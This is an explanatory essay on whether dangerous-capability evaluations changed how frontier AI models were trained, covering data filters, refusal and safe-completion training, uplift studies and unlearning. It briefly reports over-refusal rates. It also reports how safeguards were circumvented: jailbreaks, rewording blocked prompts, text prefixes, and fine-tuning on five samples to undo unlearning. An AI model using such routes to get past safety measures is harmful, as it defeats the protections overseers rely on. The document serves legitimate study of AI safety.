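# Whether dangerous capability findings changed how frontier AI models were trained

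## How a test result could change training

Companies test their most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for dangerous capabilities. These tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, assess whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, chiefly by aiding work on biological or chemical weapons or by attacking computer systems. The best-known consequences affect finished models, as when a company delays a release, restricts who may use the model, or adds filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, reports that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

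A company could also train its models differently. It could remove virology papers from a model's training text, teach the model to refuse certain questions, or decide not to give it practice at breaking into software. Companies publish little about training, so it is hard to tell whether they did any of this because of test results. Judging that takes some knowledge of how they make a model and when they test it.

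### From raw text to release

Developers begin by gathering text and other data, much of it from the internet, and cleaning it. They remove duplicates and harmful content, and can also remove examples containing dangerous knowledge. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from this data. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

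Post-training shapes the base model's behaviour and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on further examples of a chosen kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward may depend on human preferences or on whether mathematics or code is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Test results therefore routinely inform training at this stage, though this practice is not specific to weapons or cyberattacks.

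During training, developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also calls them snapshots. The checkpoint a company proposes to release is the release candidate. The company then builds a working system around it, and that system may include filters that block harmful requests or answers.

### What the tests measure, and when

The cheapest evaluations are sets of questions that a company can run automatically, comparing the score with those of earlier models. Others test particular skills that experts regard as obstacles to an attack, such as laboratory technique. The most realistic simulate a large part of the attack, sometimes with human participants, and can measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model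 Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of biology novices who attempt technical tasks with a model's help while a control group uses only standard online resources. To take invented figures, if six in ten novices succeeded with the model and two in ten without it, the uplift would be 40 percentage points.

A model that declines every question about viruses will score badly whatever it knows. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training, to measure what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "low-refusal models" and says developers may give them extra training in the capability of concern, since a determined attacker might do the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of the model and a helpful-only version,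 then took the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

Companies compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protections. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Policies differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes thresholds as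 points at which a company may pause deployment, or further development, until it has sufficient protections.

A dangerous capability "finding" is often a judgment made without a conclusive measurement. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than predecessors that Anthropic had already treated that way as a precaution. A developer that cannot rule out a danger can therefore make the same decisions as it would if the danger were proven.

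METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment as typical. Results from early in training are hard to interpret. An early snapshot of a model may fail a benchmark only because it has not been fine-tuned, and the Frontier Model Forum says it is challenging to extrapolate a model's final capabilities from early snapshots. Anthropic examines several snapshots but bases its conclusion on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

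The most informative test results tend to come after pretraining has ended. The developer can still change post-training at that point, but changing the pretraining corpus would mean starting pretraining again. If a finding about one model changes a pretraining corpus at all, it will most likely be the corpus of that model's successor.

### Four places where a finding could act

The earliest change a test result could prompt is to the pretraining corpus. Pretraining data filtering means removing documents on a hazardous subject before the model learns from them, for instance by running a classifier and discarding what it marks as weapons-related. This may also remove some harmless biology or chemistry documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) groups filtering with other methods that aim to prevent a model from having harmful knowledge or abilities, and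 cautions that people can get round these methods by supplying the missing knowledge later, either while using the model or by fine-tuning it.

Developers can instead change the model's behaviour in post-training. Refusal training rewards the model for declining certain requests, and a developer that finds a model reveals too much about pathogens can add more examples on that subject, though the knowledge remains in the model. Goldman (2025) explained in a Fortune newsletter, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that post-training fixes can work in the short term but are easier to undo than filtering.

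Reinforcement learning also builds skills, and a developer can leave out tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. How much this limits the model's skill at those tasks depends on how much skill carries over from related ones. Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvements in capability.

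Finally, a test result could change what a developer does with a checkpoint. The developer might release an earlier version instead of a later one, train a faulty version further to repair it, or halt the run. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the people who make the final decision on test results typically have the authority to decide whether training continues.

All of these change the model or its training. A deployment safeguard is added around a finished model and leaves the model's knowledge in place. To prevent cyber misuse of Opus 5, for example, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe that examines the model's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which decides whether to block them. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks lifted. With the protections off, Opus 5 wrote full working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts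 on a test that used known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser, without some of the browser's normal defences.

Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of cyber misuse, but that training changed only the classifier, not Claude. Much like a classifier, refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, but it changes the model itself, so it counts as a change to training.

### Cause, coincidence and precaution

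A company might test a model for help with weapons in spring and filter its biology data in autumn without the one having led to the other. Four questions help to tell cause from coincidence:

- Did the finding come before the change?
- Did the developer give the finding as its reason?
- Was the change specific to the domain that the developer tested?
- Would the change probably have happened anyway?

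Companies publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, when they release the model. By then the training and most of the testing are over, so the card's publication date cannot show the order in which the company made its decisions.

A technical document that describes how a model was trained and why is better evidence of the developer's reasons than a remark in an interview. An outsider's inference from the model's behaviour is weaker still, because a model that answers virology questions badly may have been trained on filtered data or may simply be poor at virology.

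Developers clean data and teach refusals for many purposes, so a training change is stronger evidence of a test's influence when it closely matches what was tested. Removing duplicate web pages has no evident connection with a weapons test, but if a developer removes papers on a narrow class of pathogens soon after a test on those same pathogens, the two are very probably connected.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the finding, so the last question can only be answered in terms of likelihood. If the developer had already made the same change to earlier models, or if competitors made it with no comparable finding of their own, the finding was probably not needed. A change that had a downside for the developer, such as weaker answers for paying biologists, is harder to explain without the finding.

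A developer may also act as a precaution, before it has any test result. The Frontier Model Forum says that when the assessment team expects a model to go well beyond current capabilities or to develop high-risk ones, the team may study the threats in advance and recommend "pre-emptive strategies like modifying training data". For cases in which tests during training confirm a concerning capability, the Forum lists tighter security, access controls and additional guardrails, but not changes to training data. On the industry's own account, then, changing the training data looks more like a precaution than a response to a finding.

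Whether a change in training counts as a response to a test result depends heavily on dates. In an invented example, a company has a model called Heron 1 and is preparing Heron 2. In February it finds that novices with access to Heron 1 do much better at planning virology work than a control group. In April its engineers respond by building a filter that removes certain virology papers, and they cite the February result. Pretraining of Heron 2 begins in May.

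Now suppose that the engineers built the filter in January because they expected Heron 2 to be good at virology, and that the Heron 1 test result still came out in February. Pretraining again begins in May with the same papers filtered out. This time the filter is a precaution, and the February result at most confirmed a decision the company had already made. Heron 2 would be the same model in both cases, and its system card could include the same sentence about filtered data.

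The precaution may well be safer than a change made after a test result, since it is taken before a dangerous model exists. But it shows that a forecast, rather than a test result, changed training.

### Why the record is thin

System cards cover tests in far more detail than training. The Opus 5 card runs to more than 190 pages, and nearly thirty of them deal with chemical, biological and cyber evaluations and the related safeguards. Only one sentence covers how the training data was filtered. In it, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" but does not say what the classification looked for, so readers cannot tell from it whether Anthropic filtered out weapons data.

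Companies have commercial reasons for being so brief. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting them sometimes requires limiting disclosure, but notes that these limits make independent study harder. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, told Goldman that developers also worry about copyright claims. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said of filtering out hazardous data.

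*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" as appropriate. They also promised public transparency, except where this would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society.

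Disclosure has, if anything, become worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they make public, put the average at 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and found companies least open about their training data and computing power. The index's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41. Part of the fall may be due to the team making several indicators harder to satisfy that year. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that scored zero for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. Only 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024.

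Even a sentence that mentions weapons may not show whether a test result changed training. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. It wrote in the model card that it had filtered the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. In this statement, which Goldman quotes, OpenAI identified the domain and the stage of training. It said the purpose was to improve the model's safety and did not mention a test result. Because the filters were older than the model, a finding could have prompted them only if it came before GPT-4o's pretraining.

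## Expert testing, refusal data and the first weapons-data filters, 2023 and 2024

### From expert findings to refusals

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an early case in which outside testers' findings about weapons clearly changed a model's training. Before the release, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biorisk and international security to try to prompt the model into dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used these experts' recommendations and training data to change the model. For example, it collected additional data to improve GPT-4's ability to refuse requests about synthesising dangerous chemicals.

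OpenAI published two answers to illustrate the change, both to a prompt about making a dangerous chemical at home from simple ingredients and kitchen supplies. An early version of GPT-4 gave steps and a chemical scheme, which OpenAI redacted. The version released on 14 March declined.

The testers' broader findings on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons were mixed. They compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on a set of questions and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the information would most help people without formal scientific training. The model could identify mutations that alter how harmful a pathogen is, and it readily re-engineered some harmful compounds already described online. But the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, and its answers were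 often vague, impractical or wrong, especially when they asked for multi-step instructions. OpenAI believed that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to make a weapon.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn such findings into refusals. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked GPT-4's outputs, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. OpenAI could tell the contractors to favour refusals for certain kinds of request. It also used GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric, sorting each into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The method worked for any subject, but somebody had to supply the prompts, and few contractors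 would know how a chemist might disguise a request for a toxic compound.

The expert testing came before the change, OpenAI cited it as the reason, and the new data covered the same kind of request the experts had tried. OpenAI would have trained GPT-4 to refuse some weapons requests anyway, since its other examples include requests about bombs and unlicensed guns. Without the experts' tests, the company would probably have covered chemistry less thoroughly.

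The effect of the added data is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but it gave no separate figure for chemistry and warned that some prompts, known as jailbreaks, could still defeat the refusals. Post-training also did not appear to remove much knowledge in general, since GPT-4 performed equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after it. The only content filter OpenAI described for GPT-4's pretraining data removed erotic text. The company withheld almost everything else about how it built the dataset, so it may have used other filters.

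Four months later, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described a similar sequence in biology. The company said it had spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who learned to jailbreak its model and worked through a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to the public version. The model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but frequent in others, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic judged that the added risk was probably small at the time but growing fast, and that it might become real within two to three years.

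Anthropic also reported in the post that "straightforward changes in the training process" meaningfully reduced harmful outputs by helping the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. It cited its work on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, partly by having the model criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic also found that classifier-based filters made it harder to extract a chain of expert-level answers. It wrote that it had now deployed "these" in its public model, apparently meaning both the training changes and the filters.

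Anthropic said its red teaming led to the changes in training. It gave no figures, did not describe the training data and showed no answers from before and after, so outsiders have only the company's word for how much the changes achieved. OpenAI's single pair of answers is not much stronger evidence of general behaviour, but it does show what changed.

Anthropic's forecast was partly correct. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, reported a small controlled study in which a newer Claude model somewhat improved novices' performance on weapons-related tasks. But even the best plan by a participant with access to the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality.

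### An uplift study with no reported effect on training

OpenAI tried to measure uplift, which red teaming alone does not do, in a controlled study published in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4.

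Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks that followed the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Each task involved a different process and biological agent, so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish. Graders scored the written answers out of 10 for accuracy and completeness, without knowing who had used the model. Accuracy measured whether an answer included the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out.

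| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version without refusals | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | Standard version | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

None of these gains was statistically significant under the test that OpenAI chose. OpenAI had compared the participants on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes as many as 50 comparisons. Because some of that many differences will look significant by chance, it used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance cut-off by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, this lowers a cut-off of 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had examined only total accuracy, without a correction.

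The lack of statistical significance is only weakly reassuring, because the study had about 25 people in each arm and could detect only very large effects. OpenAI acknowledged this and pointed out that ordinary statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it considered more concerning. That number was higher among people with access to GPT-4 on almost every task, but again not significantly.

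OpenAI said that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the results. That seems fair, since a study too small to detect a moderate effect cannot rule one out. The study also tested only written answers, not whether anyone could carry out the steps in a laboratory. Participants had no more than five hours, and the model they used had no web browsing or other tools.

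Gryphon designed the tasks and the scoring rubrics, its expert graded the answers, and its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, co-wrote the study. The firm also worked for other developers. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum that since February 2023 the firm had done red teaming, evaluations and controlled experiments with the developers of leading models.

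The students in the study used the standard GPT-4, and by a rough text search about 10 percent of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 percent for the experts. OpenAI observed that participants with the standard version spent a non-trivial amount of time trying to get around its safety mechanisms. Refusals may partly explain why the students gained less, but the two groups also differed in expertise, and the study cannot separate these causes.

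OpenAI reported no change to training as a result of the evaluation. It said the evaluation could serve as a "tripwire" signaling a need for caution and more testing, but that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It said it would next do more research and develop better evaluations.

### The weapons filter in GPT-4o

By 2024 OpenAI was also removing weapons material from pretraining data. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) that it screened the data with safety classifiers and its Moderation API, an existing tool for detecting harmful content. It wanted to remove material that might lead to harmful output or create "information hazards". It listed child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) material, but not cyberattacks.

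OpenAI called filtering "an additional layer of defense". It wrote that most effective testing and mitigation happened after pretraining, because filtering alone could not deal with harms that depend on context. It did not disclose how much CBRN material it removed or how the classifiers distinguished hazardous science from ordinary science.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for biological threats under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The framework then rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories, and a model's highest category rating became its overall rating. GPT-4o was rated medium overall only because its text had marginally crossed into medium for persuasion.

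The biological rating drew on a study like the one with GPT-4, in which experts and novices worked with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse requests. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-4o scored 69 percent on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting related to biological risk, based on the consensus of ten attempts at each question. The company concluded that the model did not advance the creation of biological threats enough to earn a medium rating.

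These results cannot have prompted the filter. GPT-4o's pretraining data ran up to October 2023, and outside testers were already working with early checkpoints in March 2024. Any finding that prompted the filter must have come from an earlier model. The GPT-4 red teaming is the obvious candidate, since it had shown by March 2023 that a model could speed up research on weapons. OpenAI may also have known the results of its uplift study while preparing GPT-4o, but it has not said when it built the filter.

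Given the dates, a test finding could therefore have prompted the filter, but OpenAI did not cite one. It listed CBRN alongside hateful content and violence in a general clean-up, and it used a moderation tool that served many other purposes. The filter looks more like a precaution than a response to a particular test. Experience with GPT-4 probably made weapons information a more obvious category to filter, but this is an inference.

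The low rating also does not show that the filter was unnecessary. OpenAI described it as a rating "before mitigations", but the model had presumably learned from data that the company had already filtered. Without the filter, GPT-4o might have scored higher or the same, and OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained on unfiltered data. The question still mattered after GPT-4o because the company reused the filters for its open-weight model of August 2025.

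The visible changes to GPT-4o that resulted from testing concerned its new voice features. For example, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify a person from their voice, and its rate of correct refusals rose from 83 percent in an early version to 98 percent in the released one.

### Removing knowledge after pretraining

In 2024 researchers explored unlearning, an alternative to refusals and filtering in which a developer trains a finished model further to remove selected knowledge. In principle, a developer could find a dangerous capability, remove it and release the model without repeating pretraining.

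Progress required a public measure of hazardous knowledge, because companies kept their own tests private. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

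A public list of weapons questions could help an attacker, so the team asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material. Some questions cover precursors, such as research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which comes before the development of new viruses. Others cover components, such as the parts of a cyberweapon, or neighbouring topics in chemistry. The team also removed sensitive and export-controlled information. It expected that a model which lost the nearby knowledge would lose much of the dangerous knowledge too.

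Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25 percent. Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP does not test laboratory work, and the team deliberately left out some sensitive areas, including further material on the release of pandemic pathogens.

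The same paper introduced an unlearning method called CUT, known in later papers as RMU. It works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Training pushes these activations in a direction that disrupts the model's use of hazardous knowledge when it reads hazardous documents, and keeps the model close to its original state when it reads harmless text. Li and colleagues reported that the method greatly lowered WMDP scores while mostly preserving general ability. They also reported that neither adversarial attacks nor linear probes, simple tools for reading information out of activations, could recover the knowledge.

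They thought unlearning could counter both jailbreaks and users who restored filtered knowledge by fine-tuning. A company that served its model over the internet could apply unlearning after a user fine-tuned the model and before anyone used the result. They accepted that unlearning would also harm legitimate users, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. They suggested giving approved professionals access to the unrestricted model.

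Stronger tests soon undermined the claim of robustness. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (September 2024), researchers attacked models after unlearning and recovered much of the hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on just five samples of the supposedly forgotten material effectively reversed the unlearning, and a model treated with RMU nearly regained its original performance. Removing the directions in the activations that were responsible for the unlearning also restored the knowledge in most cases.

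Some of these attacks need access to the model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service, which a company can restrict. But the researchers also found prefixes, strings of text placed before a question, that brought much of the knowledge back without any change to the model. RMU did hide the knowledge better than ordinary safety training did. When the researchers tried to read answers directly from the model's intermediate layers, accuracy fell close to chance.

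A low WMDP score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. A model that never learned the material and one whose knowledge of it was suppressed can both score near 25 percent, but five samples may be enough to restore the suppressed knowledge. A developer that relied on the score alone could believe it had removed a capability that an attacker could easily restore. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists testing on separate, held-out data among the ways to verify removal, but a model can also fail held-out questions while the knowledge remains recoverable.

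OpenAI did not list unlearning among the safeguards in the GPT-4o card. Academic researchers continued to study it, still using the 2024 benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares a newer method with RMU on two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. The newer method produced lower scores on the biology and cyber questions and slightly better general knowledge. By then, other researchers had returned to filtering. From August 2025, they published experiments testing whether knowledge a model had never learned would be harder to restore.

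## OpenAI's safety training on biology, September 2024 to August 2025

### Medium ratings and new refusal policies

In September 2024 OpenAI released its next family of models after GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In their system card, OpenAI (2024) rated both medium for biological threats, compared with low for GPT-4o, because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal and non-experts would still lack the necessary laboratory skills. Under the Preparedness Framework of the time, the company could release a model that remained at medium after safety training, so the rating did not oblige it to change anything.

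OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, again with a medium risk rating. The *o1 system card* (2024) reports that the company had strengthened its safeguards "with a focus on CBRN and Persuasion given these risks recently rose to Medium". It lists the removal of sensitive CBRN content from training data, further safety post-training and new refusal policies for CBRN.

The tests behind the rating had mixed results. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare o1's answers on biological threats with answers written by other experts. A version of o1 without safety training won 75 percent of the comparisons for accuracy and 80 percent for ease of carrying out in a laboratory. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the released version scored 59 percent, which OpenAI described as an 18 percent improvement over GPT-4o. But every model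 scored below the median expert's 42 percent when asked to find the errors in common laboratory protocols. Other experts who tried to design novel weapons with o1's help found that it summarised the literature well but added little to existing resources.

OpenAI said it wrote the new refusal policies because of the medium rating, and the order of events supports this. The rating came in September, and the policies that followed dealt specifically with CBRN. OpenAI would have trained o1 to refuse weapons requests anyway, as it had done with GPT-4, but without the rating it would have had less reason to write new policies on the subject.

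The data filter is weaker evidence that capability findings changed training. OpenAI had already said that it filtered CBRN material out of the training data for GPT-4o, whose biological risk it rated low. Since o1-preview was an early version of o1, o1's pretraining had very probably ended before September. The December card may describe a filter OpenAI already had, or one it meant to widen for later models.

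It is unclear how much the new policies achieved. The released versions of o1-preview and o1 refused so consistently at certain stages of threat creation that OpenAI left their overall results out of the expert comparison. This shows that refusal training had an effect, but o1-preview came out three months before OpenAI described the new policies, so they may not explain its refusals.

Another OpenAI product, deep research, uses an early version of the o3 model to search the web and write long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) also gives it a medium rating for CBRN. OpenAI reused safety datasets from o1, added some about browsing, updated some of its safety policies, and trained the model further to refuse disallowed requests. OpenAI said it did this because web research might produce detailed guidance for dangerous or violent activities. Its example was a tester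 who had used the tool to find a violent group's communication channels, so the change had no specific link to a biological finding.

Deep research also did slightly worse than o1 on OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests, giving acceptable answers to 97 percent of them, compared with 99 percent for o1. It was better at helping with harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as translating a sentence about a bomb, complying with 86 percent of them, compared with 79 percent for o1. Refusing such requests is called over-refusal, and OpenAI later cited it as one reason for changing its method.

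### The unconfirmed rebuild of April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 under a revised Preparedness Framework with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In the models' system card, OpenAI placed both below High for biological and chemical capability. Even so, o3 scored 42 percent on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), while human experts averaged 22.6 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialisms.

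OpenAI may also have rebuilt its safety training data for o3 and o4-mini, with new refusal prompts on biological threats and malware, but this is unconfirmed. The models' system card does not mention a rebuild in its description of data and training, which closely resembles the one for o1-preview. That description mentions filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content, but not biology.

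OpenAI's general refusal tests show no clear benefit from rebuilding its safety training data, if it did so. On the harder set of disallowed requests, o3 gave acceptable answers 92 percent of the time, the same as o1. It helped with 84 percent of harmless requests, compared with 86 percent for o1. But these tests have no separate category for biology, so an improvement there might not show up in the results.

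A change outside the models is better documented than changes to their training. OpenAI ran a reasoning monitor alongside o3 and o4-mini to detect prompts about dangerous materials, according to CADE's news report *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The company's testers spent 1,000 hours identifying unsafe conversations, and the monitor blocked 98.7 percent of risky prompts in a simulation. The simulation did not account for users who reword a blocked question and try again. Because the monitor is a deployment safeguard, its success doesn't show what o3 itself had learned to refuse.

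### Treating models as High without definitive evidence

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the High capability level in biology, meaning that they could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. It planned to keep training models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. Other requests, such as some about virology experiments, immunology or genetic engineering, are dual-use, with both legitimate and harmful applications. For these, OpenAI planned to train models to give high-level insights useful to experts and withhold the detail a novice would need.

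OpenAI said that it tested models' capabilities regularly during training. In principle, a worrying result could have led it to change the rest of the run, but OpenAI gave no example of this. It said that it had already applied initial versions of the plan to models below the threshold, including o3, and had learned from doing so. The plan was therefore a precaution, and OpenAI wrote that it did not want to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) noted that Anthropic had activated new precautions with Claude 4 a month earlier.

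ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology. The second was GPT-5 Thinking, the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, on 7 August. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 Thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It described the model as "on the cusp" and said it had treated it as High mainly to prepare for more capable updates.

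The test results explain OpenAI's uncertainty. GPT-5 Thinking scored 41.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly below o3. In SecureBio's long exercise on designing plasmids (small rings of DNA used in laboratory work), versions of the two models without refusal training scored 0.825 and 0.830. SecureBio's testers found the two models broadly similar in capability. OpenAI had placed o3 below High four months earlier, so GPT-5 Thinking's High designation reflected greater caution more than an increase in measured biological skill.

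For both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI used a taxonomy of biological information that it had drawn up with the help of its study of likely threats. The taxonomy has three main categories:

- **Biological weaponisation** covers help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** covers any help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or use of a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
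- **Low-risk dual-use biology** covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to refuse all weaponisation requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It then measured how often the model answered acceptably without any outside filter. On difficult prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, the share of acceptable answers rose from 82.9 percent for o3 to 92.1 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. On a selection of risky prompts resembling real traffic, it rose from 89.9 to 95.7 percent.

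### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with a new method, safe-completion training, which rewards a model for the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, explained the method and why the company adopted it. Earlier safety training had taught models to decide from the user's apparent intent whether to help fully or refuse. The researchers showed how fragile this was with two requests for the same electrical details for igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began by asking how to light the material.

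Choosing between answering and refusing is especially awkward in biology, where Yuan and colleagues say most high-risk questions are dual-use. Refusing virology questions broadly turns away students and researchers, but answering them means some answers will contain dangerous detail. Better guesses about intent do not solve this, because an honest student and a careful attacker can send identical questions.

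OpenAI therefore changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for a harmful act to whether the answer would meaningfully facilitate the act, for instance through step-by-step procedures or help with troubleshooting. Under the new policy, the model may give a general account of how car thieves operate, but not targeted instructions. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still decline to give even general information.

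Training begins with a supervised stage. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer in one of three forms: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Another model discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer, without the policy text, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy by itself. Most of this stage comes from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3, but those models were trained only to choose between complying and refusing.

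The main difference lies in the reinforcement learning that follows. For each answer, one grader gives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, where 0 means a severe or definite violation and 1 means full compliance with the policy. A second grader gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward *r* is the product of the two:

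*r* = *h* × *s*

A pharmacy student might ask how manufacturers keep live-virus vaccines stable in storage. The question is harmless, but a complete formulation and drying procedure might also help someone preserve a dangerous virus. Refusal training requires the developer to classify the question as allowed or disallowed, so the model learns either to give the full procedure or to refuse to answer at all. A small change in wording may also change the classification.

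With safe-completion training, the model can explain that manufacturers may freeze-dry a vaccine and add protective ingredients, say why temperature matters, and refer the student to the published product information. It leaves out quantities and process settings. The scores below are invented, but the rewards are calculated from them using OpenAI's formula.

| Possible answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
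|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| General explanation with a few procedural details | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

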